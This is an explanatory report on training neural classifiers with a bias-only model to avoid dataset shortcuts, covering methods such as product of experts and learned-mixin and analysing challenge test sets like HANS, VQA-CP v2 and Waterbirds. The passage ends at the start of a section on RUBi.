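# Debiasing neural classifiers with a bias-only model, and whether the gains hold on out-of-distribution tests

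## What is dataset bias, and how does a bias-only model counter it?

Dataset bias, also called a shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a set of training data but isn't part of the task. A neural network can score well by learning such a pattern, then fail on data where the pattern no longer holds. "Bias" here does not mean unfair treatment of social groups. In 2019 several research groups published versions of the same remedy. They train a second model on the shortcut alone, use it during training to steer the main classifier away from the shortcut, and then discard it.

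A neural classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. It computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is 0.41 if that probability is 0.67 and 2.41 if it is 0.09. Because the loss depends only on these probabilities, it is the same whether the classifier reaches them from a superficial cue or from the meaning of a sentence.

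Much of the research on this problem began with natural language inference (NLI). Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The quickest way to write a contradiction is often to negate something. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

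Such short cuts, taken by thousands of workers, leave patterns in the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, which in principle can't be labelled without the premise. It still got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI right, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network instead of word counts. They reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 84% of the hypotheses with "no" are contradictions. Negation is the easiest cue to explain, but Gururangan and colleagues point out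 that even the most predictive words are infrequent. The classifier must therefore be adding up many weak signals, such as generic words like "outdoors" for entailment, clauses of purpose for neutral, and sentence length.

An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut predicts its label correctly and bias-conflicting if it predicts the label wrongly. "I love dogs" followed by "I don't love cats" is bias-conflicting, since the second sentence contains a negation but does not contradict the first. Such pairs are rare. In the MNLI training split used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), 1,521 of 206,175 examples (less than 1%) are entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These few examples add very little to the training loss of a network that associates those words with contradiction.

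In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) tested how strong a shortcut must be before a network uses it. They put the name of a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, it was the true label at a rate they set and a random label otherwise. In testing, it was always random. Ordinary networks kept their accuracy when the shortcut was weak. Once the added word matched the true label in more than about 60% of training examples, test accuracy fell, and at 90% it had dropped by around 20 points.

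He and colleagues also give the definition that most of this work relies on, at least implicitly. Split the input *x* into a part *b* that carries the shortcut and a part *g* that carries the task, and write *p* for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities in the test data. Dataset bias is then the case where

p(b) = q(b), but p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b).

The word "not" may be as common in testing as in training, but how often the label *y* is "contradiction" when "not" is present changes. The relation between *g* and the label is assumed to stay the same. The bias therefore lies in the relation between "not" and the label, and deleting the word is not a solution because it changes the sentence's meaning. The definition also depends on *q*, which is unknown during training. The training data doesn't show which reliable patterns are part of the task and which are shortcuts, so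 someone has to supply that knowledge from outside.

### The common template

One could drop the training examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. Gururangan et al. pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which creates a new shortcut. When He et al. removed the examples that a hypothesis-only model could solve, the MNLI accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, fell from 84.5% to 65.5%.

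The methods in this report change the training and leave the data as it is. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) describe the procedure most plainly in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first build a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the shortcut and little else. They then train the main model in combination with it, so that the training loss depends on both. At test time, they use the main model alone.

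*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) shows why combining the two models has an effect, using an example from visual question answering, where the input is an image and a question about it. The shortcut is that bananas in the training data are mostly yellow. Suppose the question is what colour the banana is, the banana is yellow, and the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8. The bias-only model, which receives only the question, also favours "yellow" and raises the joint probability to 0.94. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the bias-only model still favours "yellow", the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the main model can reduce it only by using the image.

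Because the bias-only model already supplies the shortcut, the main model gains little by learning it too, so removing the bias-only model should also remove the shortcut. But the method doesn't prevent the main model from learning the shortcut. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that bias-aligned examples contribute less to training, so the main model in effect learns from a smaller dataset. In the extreme case, it has no examples left to learn from. This happened in the experiment by He and colleagues when the planted word revealed every training label, because a bias-only model that had learned the word left the main model with no errors to correct.

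Papers often describe these methods as model-agnostic because they act through the loss or the training procedure and so place few demands on the main model's architecture. He et al. applied theirs to BERT, a recurrent network and a model that ignores word order, and Cadene et al. applied theirs to several architectures for visual question answering. The bias-only model, however, is specific to the task and the shortcut. The user has to supply it or, when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, obtain it by training a deliberately weak model. He et al. acknowledge that their own results "largely rely on task-specific prior knowledge".

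### Building a bias-only model for a known bias

Clark and colleagues look for features that correlate with the label in training but, as far as anyone knows, not in the test set. Sometimes a bias-only model is built by withholding part of the input. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) give theirs the hypothesis without the premise for natural language inference, and the claim without the evidence for fact verification. But any predictor can serve as the bias-only model, and most of those in the table below don't rely on withholding input. All but the first come from Clark and colleagues.

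| Task | Input to the bias-only model | Shortcut it captures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | The hypothesis alone | Certain words go with certain labels | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues; He and colleagues |
| NLI | Five word-overlap features | Shared words mean entailment | Clark and colleagues |
| Visual question answering | Question type, one of 65 (such as "What color is") | The usual answer to that type of question | Clark and colleagues |
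| Reading comprehension | TF-IDF score of each sentence against the question | The answer is in the sentence that most resembles the question | Clark and colleagues |
| Reading comprehension | Named-entity tags in the passage | The answer is the kind of entity that training questions ask for | Clark and colleagues |

TF-IDF is a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. A named-entity tagger marks words as names of people, places or organizations.

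The reading-comprehension model shows how much knowledge can go into such a design. Its test set contains distractor sentences, which other researchers wrote to resemble the question without answering it. Clark and colleagues built two versions of the TF-IDF model, one using all the words and one leaving out pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. The second version helped more, but it relies on knowing how one test set was made, and a user facing unknown data would not have that knowledge.

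The word-overlap model captures a shortcut that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a network could learn a second shortcut for them instead of abandoning the rule. Clark and colleagues use five features: whether the hypothesis is a sub-sequence of the premise, whether all its words occur there, what share of them do, and the average and the maximum of a distance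 between the words of the two sentences. A shallow linear classifier turns these into probabilities.

Clark and colleagues constrain the bias-only model to give neutral and contradiction the same probability. The word-overlap rule separates entailment from the other two labels but can't distinguish between those two, so the constraint limits the model to the distinction it is meant to capture. If the model found an incidental way to separate neutral from contradiction, the main model would be pushed less to learn that difference, with no benefit in return. McCoy and colleagues likewise gave their challenge set only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart. For example, given "The judge helped the actor," the sentence "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, but many readers would call it a contradiction. Karimi Mahabadi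 and colleagues weight neutral and contradiction equally in the loss of their own word-overlap model. Clark and colleagues also rebalance the training data so that entailment and non-entailment have equal total weight, which stops the bias-only model from merely learning which answer is more frequent.

A bias-only model can also capture too much. He et al. compared three on SNLI: a hypothesis-only BERT with 61.8% accuracy, a classifier on handcrafted overlap and negation features with 76.7%, and a model that sums the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring order, with 81.2%. The last captures more than bias, because the words in two sentences are good evidence of how their meanings relate. When it served as the bias-only model, the accuracy of a main model that also ignores word order dropped from 85.3% to 62.6% on the ordinary SNLI test set. With the hypothesis-only model, it dropped only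 to 83.9%. A bag-of-words model can already represent most of what that main model can, so the main model had little left to learn.

Hypothesis-only models also learn more than dataset bias. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, the model correctly rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient and accepted that experts were. These judgments reflect knowledge about the world, which would hold in any test set. Memorization is another risk, because the bias-only model usually trains on the same examples as the main model. If it memorizes them, it will be confident on all of them, including those where the shortcut plays no part. Clark and colleagues note this risk and rely on their bias-only models being too simple to overfit much.

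### One model after the other, or both at once

Clark and colleagues, like He and colleagues, train in two stages. They first train the bias-only model, then freeze its parameters and train only the main model on the combined loss. Cadene and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together, end to end. The main argument for this is that it saves a separate training run. On HANS, the word-overlap challenge set of McCoy and colleagues, BERT reached 67.9% with the two-stage product of experts (an ensemble that multiplies the two models' probabilities) and 66.3% with the end-to-end one. The two groups used somewhat different overlap features, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the order of training matters much.

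End-to-end training requires a precaution because the two models often share an encoder, the part of a network that turns text into vectors. In the system of Cadene and colleagues, the question encoder feeds both the main model and the question-only branch, which has its own loss for guessing answers from the question. If the gradient of that loss reached the encoder, training would shape the encoder's vectors to make such guessing easy. The main model keeps the encoder after the branch is removed, so it would end up with the pattern it was meant to avoid. Cadene and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at the encoder, so the question-only loss updates only the branch's own layers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do the same for any parameters the two models share. The problem does not arise with a separate bias-only model that is trained beforehand and then frozen.

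Debiasing methods that use a bias-only model fall into three families. Ensemble methods merge the two models' predictions during training and compute the loss on the result, as in the banana example. Weighting methods keep the main model's predictions separate and use the bias-only model to set how much each training example counts. Adversarial methods train a classifier to predict the label from partial input, and train the main model's encoder to make that classifier fail. They reverse the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in whatever direction makes the label harder for the classifier to predict.

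## Which test sets are used, and what shifts in each?

An in-distribution test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training works there too. To test whether a classifier depends on the shortcut, researchers need data in which the shortcut predicts the label less well, and they have built such sets for a few known biases. Some of these sets remove the correlation between the shortcut and the label, while others reverse it, so a gain means something different on each kind.

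A small calculation shows why. Take a task with two labels and one cue. Let *r* be the share of test examples that are bias-aligned, *a* a classifier's accuracy on those examples, and *c* its accuracy on the bias-conflicting ones. Then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × c.

The table applies this to three invented classifiers, all trained on data where the cue points to the correct label 90% of the time.

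| Classifier | *a* | *c* | In-distribution (r = 0.9) | Cue uninformative (r = 0.5) | Cue reversed (r = 0.1) | Only conflicting examples (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on the cue | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Ignores the cue | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Leans against the cue | 40% | 90% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 90% |

The third classifier has inverted the bias and tends to choose the opposite of the label the cue suggests. It beats the first classifier by 35 points when the cue is reversed, and also beats the one that ignores the cue, but it comes last when the cue is uninformative. A researcher who looked only at the reversed set would choose it, even though it depends on the cue as much as the first classifier does. The first two rows also show that some in-distribution loss is normal, because a classifier that ignores a cue that is right 90% of the time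 loses real information.

### The bias becomes uninformative

HANS, the challenge set of McCoy and colleagues, targets the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so the shortcut always gives "entailment", which is correct for exactly half the pairs. Each of 30 templates generates 1,000 pairs. One template yields the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced", which does not follow. The templates cover three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, repeats an unbroken stretch of them, or repeats a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which every noun plausibly goes with every verb, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise.

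In HANS, a prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the correct label was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it was non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to the scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI, and doubt that the models lacked the necessary grammar. Other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on non-entailed pairs that swap the two ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both labels.

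HANS scores need to be reported separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, which each make up half the test set. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% overall, and so does one that never does. An overall score of 60% could mean 100% on one half and 20% on the other, or 60% on both. One real risk is that a model inverts its bias and predicts non-entailment too often. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data but held out the entailed pairs with a passive premise, BERT got 0% of those pairs right, perhaps because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

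FEVER-Symmetric serves the same purpose for fact verification as HANS does for inference, but is constructed differently. In the FEVER dataset, a system receives a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The wording of the claim often reveals the answer. Schuster, Shah and colleagues found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) that 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" come with the label "refutes". In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model that never saw the evidence reached 79.09% on the ordinary validation data, with only the supported and refuted claims included.

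Schuster and colleagues removed this advantage by writing a second claim-evidence pair for each original. For the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English, they wrote a claim and evidence that he is American. The evidence in each pair supports its claim, and swapping the evidence produces two refuted pairs. Every claim and every piece of evidence now occurs once with each label, so no phrase in either predicts the label, and a claim-only model can only guess. They started from 239 pairs that NSMN, then a leading system, had classified correctly, and ended with 956. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.7%, and BERT's from 86.2% to 58.3%. Since some of the new evidence is false, the set also penalizes a model that relies on facts learned in training instead of the evidence provided. A later release, which *ProoFVer* (2021) used, has 708 development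 and 712 test pairs, so scores from the two releases are not directly comparable.

In PAWS, a test set for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, the word-overlap bias falls between uninformative and reversed. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) started from the Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A classifier therefore loses little accuracy by treating shared words as shared meaning. To produce counterexamples, they swapped words of the same grammatical type and kept the results that a language model rated as fluent, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". For sentences from Wikipedia, they also produced paraphrases by translating into German and back. Five people then judged each pair.

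Paraphrases make up 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs in PAWS but only 31.3% of the Quora pairs, where the researchers used word swapping alone. BERT trained on the original Quora dataset scored over 90% on that dataset but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS, about what it would get by always answering "paraphrase". Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so a rise from 33% to 60% on this part could come from a model answering "not a paraphrase" more often regardless of the pair.

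### The bias is reversed

VQA-CP v2 is the standard test for whether a model takes the shortcut of answering a question about an image from the question's first words. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built it by rearranging VQA v2. They merged its training and validation data and grouped the questions by type and correct answer. For example, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group. Each group went entirely into either training or test, so no combination of question type and answer occurs in both. The result has about 438,000 training and 220,000 test questions. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately kept the kind of image the same and made sure the training data covers nearly all the words in the test questions.

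Giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The VQA-CP v2 score would be zero if the human annotators had always agreed on the answers. A network that receives only the question drops from 43.01% to 15.95%, and the strongest system tested, which also receives the image, drops from 59.71% to 36.33%.

With this construction, if "yes" dominates the training answers to one type of question, "no" tends to dominate the test answers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the two distributions as approximately inverse, and many published methods have exploited this. A classifier can raise its score by avoiding whatever answer was common in training, whether or not it uses the image. A gain on VQA-CP v2 alone therefore can't distinguish the second classifier in the table above from the third.

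One version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, has the same kind of shift. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the label indicates whether a digit is below 5, but a random 25% of labels are flipped. The colour, red or green, agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in testing. Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can expect at most 75%, while one that predicts the opposite of what the colour indicated in training would reach 90% on the test. A test score well above 75% would therefore be evidence that a classifier has reversed the colour rule, whereas VQA-CP v2 has no such limit to compare scores against.

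### Only bias-conflicting examples remain

The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI come from the existing test sets. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on these sets and labelled the examples it got right "easy" and those it got wrong "hard", so it scores zero on the hard subsets by construction. About 33% of the SNLI test set and 46% of the main MNLI test set are hard. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

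Selecting hard examples by a classifier's errors has the same side effect as deleting easy ones from the training data. In the hard subset, the word "no" becomes evidence against contradiction, so a model that inverts the cue benefits. The subset also includes examples that the classifier got wrong even though no strong cue pointed to the wrong label. *HypoNLI* (2020) is stricter and counts an example as hard only if its label is the opposite of what a known pattern in the hypothesis indicates.

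Adversarial SQuAD creates bias-conflicting examples by changing the input. In SQuAD, a system answers a question by picking a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distractor sentence to the end of the paragraph. The distractor resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about what city Tesla moved to in 1880, it could be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". A program changes the names, numbers and some other words in the question, generates a false answer of the right type and combines the two into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

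The two main versions are AddSent and AddOneSent. AddSent tries up to five such sentences on the system under test and keeps the one that lowers its score most, so different systems face different test sets. AddOneSent picks a sentence at random. Scores are F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. Across sixteen systems, AddSent lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Much of the larger human drop on AddSent reflects the worst-of-five selection, since one of five groups of people is likely to make a mistake for unrelated reasons. A higher score also does not necessarily mean more resistance to the distractor. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), the model with the best AddSent score got it largely by doing better on ordinary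 SQuAD, so the drop from SQuAD to AddSent is worth reporting along with the score.

In another version of Colored MNIST, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), each of the ten digits has its own colour in up to 99.5% of the training images. The paper uses two closely related test sets. The "unbiased" set has equal numbers of every combination of digit and colour, so colour carries no information about the digit, and one image in ten is bias-aligned. The bias-conflicting set leaves out that tenth. An ordinary network scored 35.34% on the unbiased set and 28.15% on the bias-conflicting set, so by the formula above it got practically every bias-aligned image right. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) uses a similar test set, with colours assigned at random. All these datasets share the name Colored MNIST, but a method's score on the ten-colour versions can't be used to judge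 how it would do on the two-colour one.

A test set with only bias-conflicting examples can't measure how much a method hurts performance on other examples. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) found that the method of Nam and colleagues did well on bias-conflicting digits but much worse on bias-aligned ones.

### Worst-group accuracy

For the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers usually report accuracy on the group that a classifier handles worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity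 photographs, the label is whether the hair is blond or dark, and the bias feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Each combination of label and bias feature is a group. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 birds in roughly the proportions of the training data:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 250 | 240 | 96% |
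| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The classifier gets 971 of the 1,000 images right, so its average accuracy is 97.1%. Giving each group equal weight lowers this to 83.75%, and worst-group accuracy is 60%. The differences are similarly large in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an undebiased model had average, equal-weight and worst-group accuracies of 98.1%, 88.1% and 70.7% on Waterbirds, and 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9% on CelebA.

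In the invented table, one more correct waterbird on land would raise the worst-group score by ten points. To reduce such noise, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, and weighted the groups by their training proportions when reporting the average. For CelebA, they kept the official test split because they could not make more photographs of blond men. A low worst-group score on CelebA thus comes from the scoring and doesn't require a shift in the test data.

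Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy under any change in the proportions of the groups, including a complete reversal of the bias. Inverting the bias does not raise a classifier's score, because its accuracy then falls on a bias-aligned group, which becomes the worst one. But the bound is guaranteed only if each group keeps the same kind of images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably, and one that had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data lost about 35%.

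### The whole source of data changes

Researchers can also test on data that other people collected or that came from other kinds of text. The topics, vocabulary and writing style then change together, but nobody controls whether the bias changes too, so it may well survive. For example, MNLI has a second test set from genres that are missing from its training data. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues still got 52.3% of it right, only slightly less than on the main test set.

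The bias may even become stronger. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on inference examples written by GPT-4. A classifier that ignores the hypothesis-only cue loses a useful signal on such data, so a lower score would not show that debiasing had failed. A higher score is closer to what a user wants than a gain on a challenge set, but it is harder to attribute to the removal of one bias. For example, *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that a model trained only on the paper's new dataset scored about 86% on MNLI. That score reflects every difference between the two training sets.

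Most papers on debiasing use "out-of-distribution" to mean something narrower than a change in where the data comes from. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* applies the term to splits in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs because of features irrelevant to the task, such as the background of an image. In most of the sets above, only one such feature shifts, and the researchers knew about it when they built the set. The challenge sets that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call "unbiased" balance one cue and leave the others unchanged.

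The sets are also unlike the data that a deployed classifier would receive. Every pair in HANS has a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, but fewer than 1% of MNLI's training pairs do. In VQA-CP v2, a sorting procedure made the distribution of test answers nearly the inverse of the training distribution, and each Waterbirds image is a bird cut out of one photo and pasted onto a background from another. Nobody chose these proportions by measuring how often a bias fails in use, so a ten-point gain on one of these sets can't be converted into an expected number of errors avoided.

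## How does training in a product of experts work?

A product of experts multiplies the class probabilities of two models and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It is the simplest of the ensembles that Clark and colleagues use to join a main model to a frozen bias-only model. Let *p* be the main model's probabilities for the classes and *b* the bias-only model's. The combined prediction is

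p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, and the softmax does the rescaling. Training lowers the cross-entropy of p̂.

A product of experts differs from ordinary training in the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction each example moves the main model's score for each class. With cross-entropy, the gradient on a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. A negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it. Ordinary training uses *p* as the predicted probability, while a product of experts uses *p̂*.

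Suppose there are three classes. The bias-only model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the main model, which has learned nothing yet, gives each class a probability of one third. The combined prediction is then also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the gradients on the three scores.

| Correct class | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| First (bias-aligned) | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 | −0.20, +0.10, +0.10 |
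| Second (bias-conflicting) | +0.33, −0.67, +0.33 | +0.80, −0.90, +0.10 |

The bias-aligned example loses more than two thirds of its effect. The bias-conflicting example raises the correct class's score by more than before, and it lowers the score of the class that the shortcut suggests by more than twice as much as before.

If the shortcut is right in 80% of such examples, as the bias-only model's 0.8 implies, the average gradient on the first score is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0, so the shortcut does not push the main model towards the first class. Under ordinary training the average is −0.47, and the main model learns the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that when the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example, while a bias-only model that gives every class the same probability leaves the ordinary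 gradient unchanged.

### Where the formula comes from

Clark and colleagues derive the formula from one assumption. Split the input into the shortcut *s* and everything else, *r*, and assume that the two are independent once the label *c* is fixed. Among contradictions, for example, hypotheses with and without "not" would then be alike in all other respects. It follows that

p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) × p(s | c, r)

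= p(c | r) × p(s | c)

∝ p(c | r) × p(c | s) / p(c),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". The first and third lines use Bayes' rule, and the second uses the assumption.

The bias-only model estimates p(c | s). The user wants the classifier p(c | r), but usually can't train it directly, because the shortcut can't be removed from the input without altering the rest. Clark and colleagues instead give the main model the whole input and train the product to predict the label, hoping that the main model will learn p(c | r). They ignore p(c) for a different reason in each task. In MNLI, the labels are equally frequent. In reading comprehension, their bias-only model can't easily learn which answers are frequent overall. In visual question answering, they want to remove the effect of these frequencies.

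He and colleagues arrived at the same objective in the same year from another direction. Their method, DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), adds the two models' raw scores before the softmax, so that the main model fits the residual, meaning whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the result is again a product of experts. He and colleagues rewrite its loss as the ordinary loss plus one term that depends on the main model,

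log(b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … ),

which is low when the main model puts its probability on classes that the bias-only model considers unlikely. They also found that training converged slowly, and gave BERT 8 passes through the data instead of 4. In their test with a planted label word, where ordinary networks lost around 20 points of accuracy, DRiFt lost at most about 5.

### Planted biases, and a case where the product overcompensates

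Clark and colleagues also planted biases in MNLI, so they knew exactly what the main model should ignore. They made three datasets by adding a token to the front of each hypothesis. In Indicator, the token matches the correct label in 80% of the training examples. In Excluder, it matches in only 3%, so it rules one label out. In Dependent, a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicates whether the first is reliable. The second token is "0" in 80% of the examples, where the first matches the label with 90% probability, and "1" in the rest, where the first is random.

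The bias-only model receives only the first token, and the main model is a recurrent network. The table shows accuracy on test data where the first token is random. The numbers in brackets are accuracy on data like the training set. The learned-mixin methods are explained below.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 (86.5) | 68.1 (83.6) | 63.2 (87.9) |
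| Reweighting | 75.4 (82.7) | 70.4 (83.3) | 69.8 (85.5) |
| Product of experts | 76.3 (81.3) | 77.3 (80.4) | 71.9 (85.0) |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 (81.4) | 77.8 (78.9) | 75.8 (77.7) |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 (77.7) | 77.9 (78.6) | 75.8 (76.7) |
| Ordinary, on data without the bias | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The gap between the two numbers in a cell measures how much the main model still uses the token. On Indicator, the product of experts reduces the gap from 17 points to 5, so it removes most of the dependence on a very simple shortcut, even though that shortcut is the bias-only model's only input.

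Excluder shows how the product differs from reweighting, which here multiplies an example's loss by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. That probability is about 0.5 for nearly every example, because the token rules out one of the three labels and leaves two. Nearly all examples therefore get about the same weight, and reweighting has little effect. The product uses the bias-only model's whole distribution, here roughly 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485. For an untrained main model, this shrinks the gradient on the excluded class from +0.33 to +0.03, so learning that the token rules out that class would reduce the loss by almost nothing.

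The product of experts does much worse in the Dependent setting, which breaks the independence assumption. The first token indicates the right label in about 79% of all examples, so the bias-only model always gives that label a high probability. When the last token is "1", that probability is far too high, and the main model, which receives the last token, corrects the combined prediction by lowering its own probability for the label. In these cases Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% on that label, where an unbiased model would give it 33%. This correction is appropriate within the ensemble, but it becomes an error in the opposite direction when the bias-only model is removed.

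Training can also push the main model toward the reverse correction. When the last token is "0", the first token indicates the correct label about 90% of the time, and the bias-only model gives that label too low a probability. The main model can therefore lower the loss by learning some of the shortcut itself, which probably accounts for much of the remaining 13-point gap.

### Learned-mixin and its gate

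To deal with such cases, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide for each example how much the bias-only model should count. In their learned-mixin method, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

where the gate g(x) is softplus(w · h). Here *h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the example and *w* is a vector that training adjusts along with everything else. The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), is always positive, which stops the gate from turning the bias-only model's preferences upside down. A gate of 1 gives the plain product. With the bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from before, a gate of 2 sharpens the first to 0.97, and a gate of 0 flattens all three to one third.

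On Dependent, the gate learned a value of 0.00 when the last token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model no longer had to cancel the bias-only model, and it gave the named label 34.5%, close to the 33% of an unbiased model. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with the product alone to 75.8% with the gate.

But if the gate goes to zero on every example, the bias-only model drops out of the loss. Training is then ordinary training, and the main model can learn the shortcut. This nearly happened on Adversarial SQuAD, where the gate averaged 0.13 and the method did no better than ordinary training.

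Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For the probabilities in the example, it is 1.10 with a gate of 0, 0.64 with a gate of 1 and 0.16 with a gate of 2, so the penalty pushes the gate upwards. On Adversarial SQuAD, the penalty raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16. But because the penalty does not depend on the correct label, it strengthens the bias-only model's part in the ensemble whether that model is right or wrong, and only the cross-entropy loss works against it. The user must choose the penalty's strength. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 2.0 and chose them on the test sets, so their scores with the penalty are optimistic.

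### RUBi's mask

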